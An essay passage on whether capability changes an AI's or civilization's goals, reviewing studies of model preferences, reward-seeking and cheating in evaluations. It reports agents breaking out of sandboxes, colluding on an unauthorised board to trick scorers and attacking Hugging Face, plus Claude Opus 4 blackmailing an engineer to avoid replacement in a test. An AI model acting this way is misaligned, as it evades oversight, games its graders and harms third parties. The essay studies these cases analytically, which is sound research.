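The differences in intelligence between humans are small compared with the gap between a human and a mind that could run a galaxy. Extending the human results to such a mind gives absurd answers. Among Swedish brothers, each standard deviation of intelligence, or 15 IQ points, went with about 0.15 more children. At that rate, a mind 100 standard deviations above average would have 15 extra children. The result for British women would instead multiply its odds of having any children by $0.79^{100}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-11}$.

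Humans also share one set of drives, so comparing clever people with less clever ones can't show what intelligence does to drives in general. For example, if every human brain protects the desire for status in the same way, comparing people with different IQs wouldn't reveal whether a differently built mind could reason its way out of that desire. The studies also didn't directly test whether learning where a want came from weakens it. To do that, researchers would have to teach some people the origin of a particular want, teach others something equally interesting, and see whether the want faded only in the first group.

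Human behaviour shows that evolved beings can defeat the reproductive purpose of a drive and still enjoy satisfying it. The same should be true of other evolved species, since natural selection works by favouring drives toward things that tended to aid reproduction. An alien species might satisfy an inherited love of new territory with simulated worlds, as humans satisfy an inherited love of sweetness with artificial sweeteners. It would then stay at home even though it still had the drive.

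A more capable species could also weaken its inherited drives directly, as humans are only beginning to do. Millions of people now take drugs such as semaglutide, which reduce appetite. Hunger is as clearly inherited as any motive, and these people have chosen to feel less of it. But they do so to lose weight or control diabetes, not because they learned that hunger evolved. If a civilization could adjust its urge to expand just as easily, the human example suggests that it would do so when the urge interfered with something else it wanted.

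## What AI models show about capability and goals

AI models are the best available subjects for testing whether goals change as capability rises. With a model, but not with a species, researchers can save copies from different stages of training, change what one copy believes, and give every copy the same choice hundreds of times.

To test whether capability changes goals, researchers would have to compare systems that differ in capability but were trained toward the same aims. If the aims differed too, researchers couldn't tell whether capability or training had changed the goals. They would also have to measure goals by what the systems do when their choices have consequences, since a language model can produce almost any opinion on request. To tell final goals from instrumental ones, they would have to arrange for something the system pursues to stop helping it achieve anything else,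 then see whether the system still pursues it.

No current comparison fully meets these conditions. Developers who build a more capable model usually also change its data and rewards, and they try to correct what its predecessor did wrong. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers at OpenAI report that more capable models seem more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being tested has already affected some alignment evaluations. So if a more capable model behaves better, it might have better goals, or it might just be better at recognising tests.

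### Choices between imagined outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce the model's choices. Each outcome $i$ gets an average utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the researchers divide the gap between the averages by the combined spread of the two utilities:

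$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The probability that the model chooses $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If $x$ averages 2 and $y$ averages 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The better one set of numbers predicts all the choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

Coherence rose with capability, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. One sign of incoherence is a loop, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model choosing at random would produce a loop in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. They also came closer to treating a gamble as worth the average of its possible results, as the expected utility formula requires.

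More capable models also ranked the outcomes more similarly. If this reflects shared values, then intelligence and goals are correlated among existing models, contrary to the no-correlation version of the orthogonality thesis. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from overlapping text. Alien civilizations wouldn't share such text, so the same process wouldn't lead them to the same values.

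The finding closest to goal preservation is that larger models were more opposed to having their strongest preferences reversed. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes in which a model preferred one to the other, described a future in which it had the opposite preference, and measured how much the model disliked that future. They add that the result doesn't show that present-day models actively resist such changes.

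Part of this trend could arise because larger models answer more consistently. Suppose small and large models dislike such reversals equally, with a true correlation of −0.6 between the size of a reversal and the model's liking for it. If random error in the small model's answers halves the correlation, researchers will measure −0.3 for the small model and something nearer −0.6 for the large one. Attachment to goals will seem to have grown when only the consistency of the answers did. Noise also affects the comparison between models, because two noisy rankings look different even when the underlying preferences match.

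The forced choice causes another difficulty, because a model that had to answer "A" or "B" couldn't express indifference or object to the question. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from such answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others, but they note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. Both are verbal responses, and the experiment doesn't show which would guide the model if it were allocating medicine.

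The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This makes it less likely that the preferences come only from the question format, but the choices were still hypothetical.

### Coherent preferences and incoherent errors

Having a consistent ranking is different from pursuing a goal consistently through a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the errors models make when they attempt the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts:

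$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

A model's errors can come from bias, a consistent tendency to go wrong in one direction, or from variance, the scatter in its errors. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would score low on this measure, while one that failed differently each time would score high.

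The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the open Qwen3 family, all became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. On a single science question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate on average, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

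Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

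Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the variance itself falls. Suppose a small model's error consists of 60 units of squared bias and 40 of variance, and a larger model's consists of 20 of each. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 50%, but the larger model does better on both measures, with a third of the squared bias and half the variance. A rising share of variance therefore isn't enough to show that very capable systems will be too disorganised to pursue a goal, which is how some people read the "hot mess" result. Their total variance would also have to stay large.

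These results are also compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*, because an agent can have consistent preferences and still fail in a different way each time it acts on them. Mazeika and colleagues measured something like the consistency of models' preferences, while Hägele and colleagues measured something like the consistency of their actions.

Random errors have more time to build up in long projects unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical in the real world because actions can be irreversible. A civilization that launched a single crewed ship couldn't average out its mistakes, whereas one that launched thousands of probes could tolerate many failures, provided they were independent.

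All of these tasks except the open-ended safety questions had a right answer, so the experiments show how models fail at assigned goals. They can't show what goals a model would pursue on its own. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks specified the intended goal well. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent pursuit of it could come to account for most of the error as models improve.

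### How training moves a model's goals

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and making behavior that earned a high score more likely. The score usually comes from an automatic grader. Most of the time, a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader will behave exactly like one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, so watching it work won't reveal which goal it has.

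In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as internal memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

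An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of this belief therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The late version may just have absorbed the documents better. To check for this kind of effect, the researchers also used programming-style tasks that set other authorities against one another, such as users against OpenAI's leaders. If the late version had simply learned more from everything it read, it should have become more responsive to every authority. But across 14 sets of programming tasks, responsiveness to the grader tended to rise, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

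This experiment is much better evidence about goals than a questionnaire, because it required the models to act and altered only their beliefs. However, the late version was more capable than the early one and had also spent longer in training that rewarded satisfying a grader, and a single run can't separate the effects of the two.

Another comparison by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to separating the effects of training and intelligence. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, alongside a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The original model's behaviour shifted towards siding with the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86. Both versions came from the same model, so the extra training is a more likely explanation for the difference than greater intelligence.

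Reinforcement learning doesn't always turn a model into a reward seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and could not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. However, Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to identify why their results differed.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make some traits more common during training. Even a slight pressure can have a large effect, because a habit that earns a little more reward than the alternatives becomes more common with every round of training. The expansionists in the toy population took over in the same way, and neither process requires anyone to want the result.

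Which motivations spread in a model may depend on how varied its training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it starts out rarer than other motivations. If a model is trained on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for one kind gets reinforced only there, whereas a habit of working out what the grader rewards could get reinforced on all 100. Varied training is also a sensible way to make a model more generally capable. If the toy model is right, capability and reward-seeking could rise together because the same training produces both, without either causing the other.

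### Capable models that behave differently

The orthogonality thesis allows equally capable models to have very different dispositions, whereas if capability determined conduct, models of similar ability should behave alike. For example, two models might be able to solve the same share of a set of programming tasks honestly, but one might cheat in 1% of its attempts and the other in half. Mazeika and colleagues found a difference of this kind in the stated preferences of models with high MMLU scores. Some tended to favour outcomes that gave an AI power by force, while others strongly opposed them.

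If the more capable models in a comparison cheated less, that would not necessarily mean that intelligence improves goals. A stronger model can complete more tasks honestly, so cheating would help it less often. Its developers may also have trained it harder against cheating, or it may have detected more often that it was being tested. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to give each model tasks that were equally hard relative to its ability, and make the tests indistinguishable from ordinary work.

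Highly capable AI models still cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic used shortcuts or forbidden actions. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

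Cheating rates would also be weak evidence of final goals, even if they differed widely between equally capable models. A model might cheat because a high score is its final goal, because it thinks the user wants a high score, or because it misunderstood the rules.

### Reaching for access without an evolved drive

Russell thought that almost any task could give a machine a reason to seek power, and LeCun and Zador disagreed. An incident in July 2026 bears on their dispute. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, each in its own isolated environment, when many of the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

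METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' activity and reasoning. They found that some 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In their reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could trick the scoring. Others were looking for solutions to their tasks, or for login credentials and shared computing infrastructure.

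So agents with no evolved drives sought access and resources that nobody had offered them. Their reasons closely match instrumental convergence, because credentials and infrastructure were useful for getting a good score whatever the exercise. Some agents took these steps because they mistakenly believed the scorer would detect their earlier cheating.

Survival was a means for some agents, which gave it up when something else served the group better. To find out how the scoring worked, the group recruited what it called "sacrificial" agents, which deliberately ended their own runs to send back information. An animal's fear of death would presumably have made this harder. It is less surprising in software, which, as Bostrom noted, may lose little by ending if others carry on its work.

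The incident doesn't show a drive to expand without limit. The agents wanted access for a particular purpose, and the records cover only a week, so they can't show whether the agents would have gone on acquiring things once their scores were safe. An informative test would be to guarantee an agent a perfect score and see whether it still collected credentials. If it did, it would have to want them for some other purpose or for their own sake.

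The agents' written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to their motives. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's actions often don't follow clearly from what it writes, and that it can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to examine what motives drove the models and how training and deployment produced those motives.

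The three explanations for the probe launched toward another star also apply to these agents. They may have wanted a high score as an end in itself. They may have wanted it for some further reason, such as avoiding changes to their goals. Or training may have favoured score-seeking habits because they earned reward, whatever the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues' method can't separate final from instrumental reward-seeking, since both make a model do what the grader rewards as long as it is being graded.

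Models' stated preferences are milder. In *Utility Engineering*, models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI more power without force, and this preference didn't change with model size. Larger models more strongly opposed gaining power by force. Models also tended to favour outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied, a result Mazeika and colleagues call preliminary. This is the closest any of these measurements comes to a wish to spread.

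This pattern also suggests that noise doesn't explain all of the findings. If larger models only showed existing preferences more clearly, their preference for peaceful power should have looked stronger too. The pattern fits better with Heylighen's view that language models learn what human authors find acceptable, since most authors approve of success and disapprove of conquest.

### What human writing could pass on

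Models may have learned some evolved human traits from their training text, and one result from *Utility Engineering* looks like an example. The researchers asked models to choose between \$1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. In larger models, the value of a delayed reward followed a hyperbolic curve more closely and an exponential one less closely. Humans also tend to discount the future hyperbolically. A model doesn't grow old or go hungry while it waits, so it is hard to see why it would discount this way unless it learned to from people.

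The shape of the curve matters a great deal for expansion. With hyperbolic discounting, a payoff after a delay $d$ is worth

$$\frac{V}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. If $k$ is 1% a year, a voyage of 10,000 years divides the payoff by 101. Exponential discounting at 1% a year divides it by about $3 \times 10^{43}$. A civilization with this human-like habit could therefore find voyages worthwhile that a steadily impatient one would never consider. Nobody should predict interstellar policy from questions about five-year payments, of course, and the model may only have been giving the answer that a person would give.

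That last doubt applies to every human trait in a language model, since a model can write convincingly as a conqueror without having a conqueror's goals. Developers also train the model to act mostly as a helpful assistant, which could weaken some of the motives it picked up from human writing and leave others in place.

There is better evidence that traits pass from one model to another through text. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits of Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Those two came largely from the "teacher" model that had written some of the training examples. Filtering out suspicious examples worked surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts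 did not.

Engels and Nanda discuss several possible explanations. One is "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up traits from text written by another model with the same starting point, even if the text is unrelated to those traits. Humans don't share a starting point with any language model, so human drives couldn't pass to a model this way. Another explanation is that some examples show a trait too mildly for the filter to catch. Human writing is full of mild ambition, in job applications, company histories and accounts of explorers. Deleting stories about conquest to make a model unambitious would probably leave most of this in.

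Later training could then strengthen or weaken the tendencies a model picked up from human writing. Geodesic, a group that studies the state of models before heavy reinforcement learning, has built a toy model of how a model's starting traits affect what it learns. It illustrates, among other effects, "rich-get-richer dynamics": a model earns rewards only for things it tries, so a habit it already shows often has more chances to earn them. A slight liking for taking control could therefore grow into a settled habit if it raised scores, though training would tend to remove it if it lowered them.

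None of this shows that a current model has inherited a human wish for territory. But if machines can acquire such wishes from writing, a civilization's machines could keep its ancestral urge to expand after the last biological member had died.

### Talk about higher awareness

A language model can sound as though it has outgrown worldly goals. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests and behaviour, reported on conversations between two copies of the model that had been given no task. The copies usually turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. Many conversations ended in spiritual language, emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

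Someone who believes that intelligence leads to higher awareness might see this as a small confirmation, because when a capable model was free to choose, its conversations turned to unity and gratitude instead of acquiring things. Some conversations turned to these themes even during tests in which the model had a specific task, so they could also displace work.

However, the setting explains much of this. The two copies had nothing to acquire and could do little except talk. Each was also replying to a partner with identical habits. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 replies, even if neither copy had any tendency toward bliss when talking to a person. Models can also draw on the large amount of mystical literature in human writing.

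The serene talk is relevant to the drive to expand only if it went along with different choices. The same system card describes a fictional scenario in which Claude Opus 4 learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless he stopped the replacement. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it few other options, so we can infer little about how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But the result shows that the same model can talk serenely in one situation and resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced in another.

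A fairer test would combine the two settings. Researchers could let two copies of a model talk until they reached the blissful state, then offer them a choice that affected how much computing power they controlled. They would offer the same choice to copies that had spent as long discussing gardening. If the blissful copies gave up more computing power, even with no sign that anyone was watching, their talk would have some connection with what they pursued.

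### A direct test of premise 4

Unlike that experiment, Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether learning where a want came from removes it. The late version of o3 has a measurable tendency to follow the grader, and researchers know where the tendency came from because it became more common during training. In this respect it resembles an inherited drive.

Researchers could train one copy of that version on documents explaining that the tendency was an accident of reinforcement learning and spread because it raised scores. They could train a second copy on equally long documents saying that its developers had carefully chosen the tendency. Both copies would then repeat the broken-promise task. If premise 4 holds for such a model, the grader's wishes should influence the first copy much less than before, and the second about as much as before. Repeating the experiment with the early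 version would show whether the effect grows with capability, although the two versions would also differ in how long they had been trained.

The main difficulty is that explaining the origin of a model's tendency can also suggest whether its developers approve of it. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues found that models that read about one authority's wishes often assumed other authorities wanted the same thing. A model that learned its tendency was an accident might conclude that its developers wanted it to stop, and stop to please them. Experimenters would therefore have to state in both copies' documents that the developers had no preference. If the copy that believed its tendency was an accident still changed more, the most likely reason would be what it had learned about the tendency's origin.
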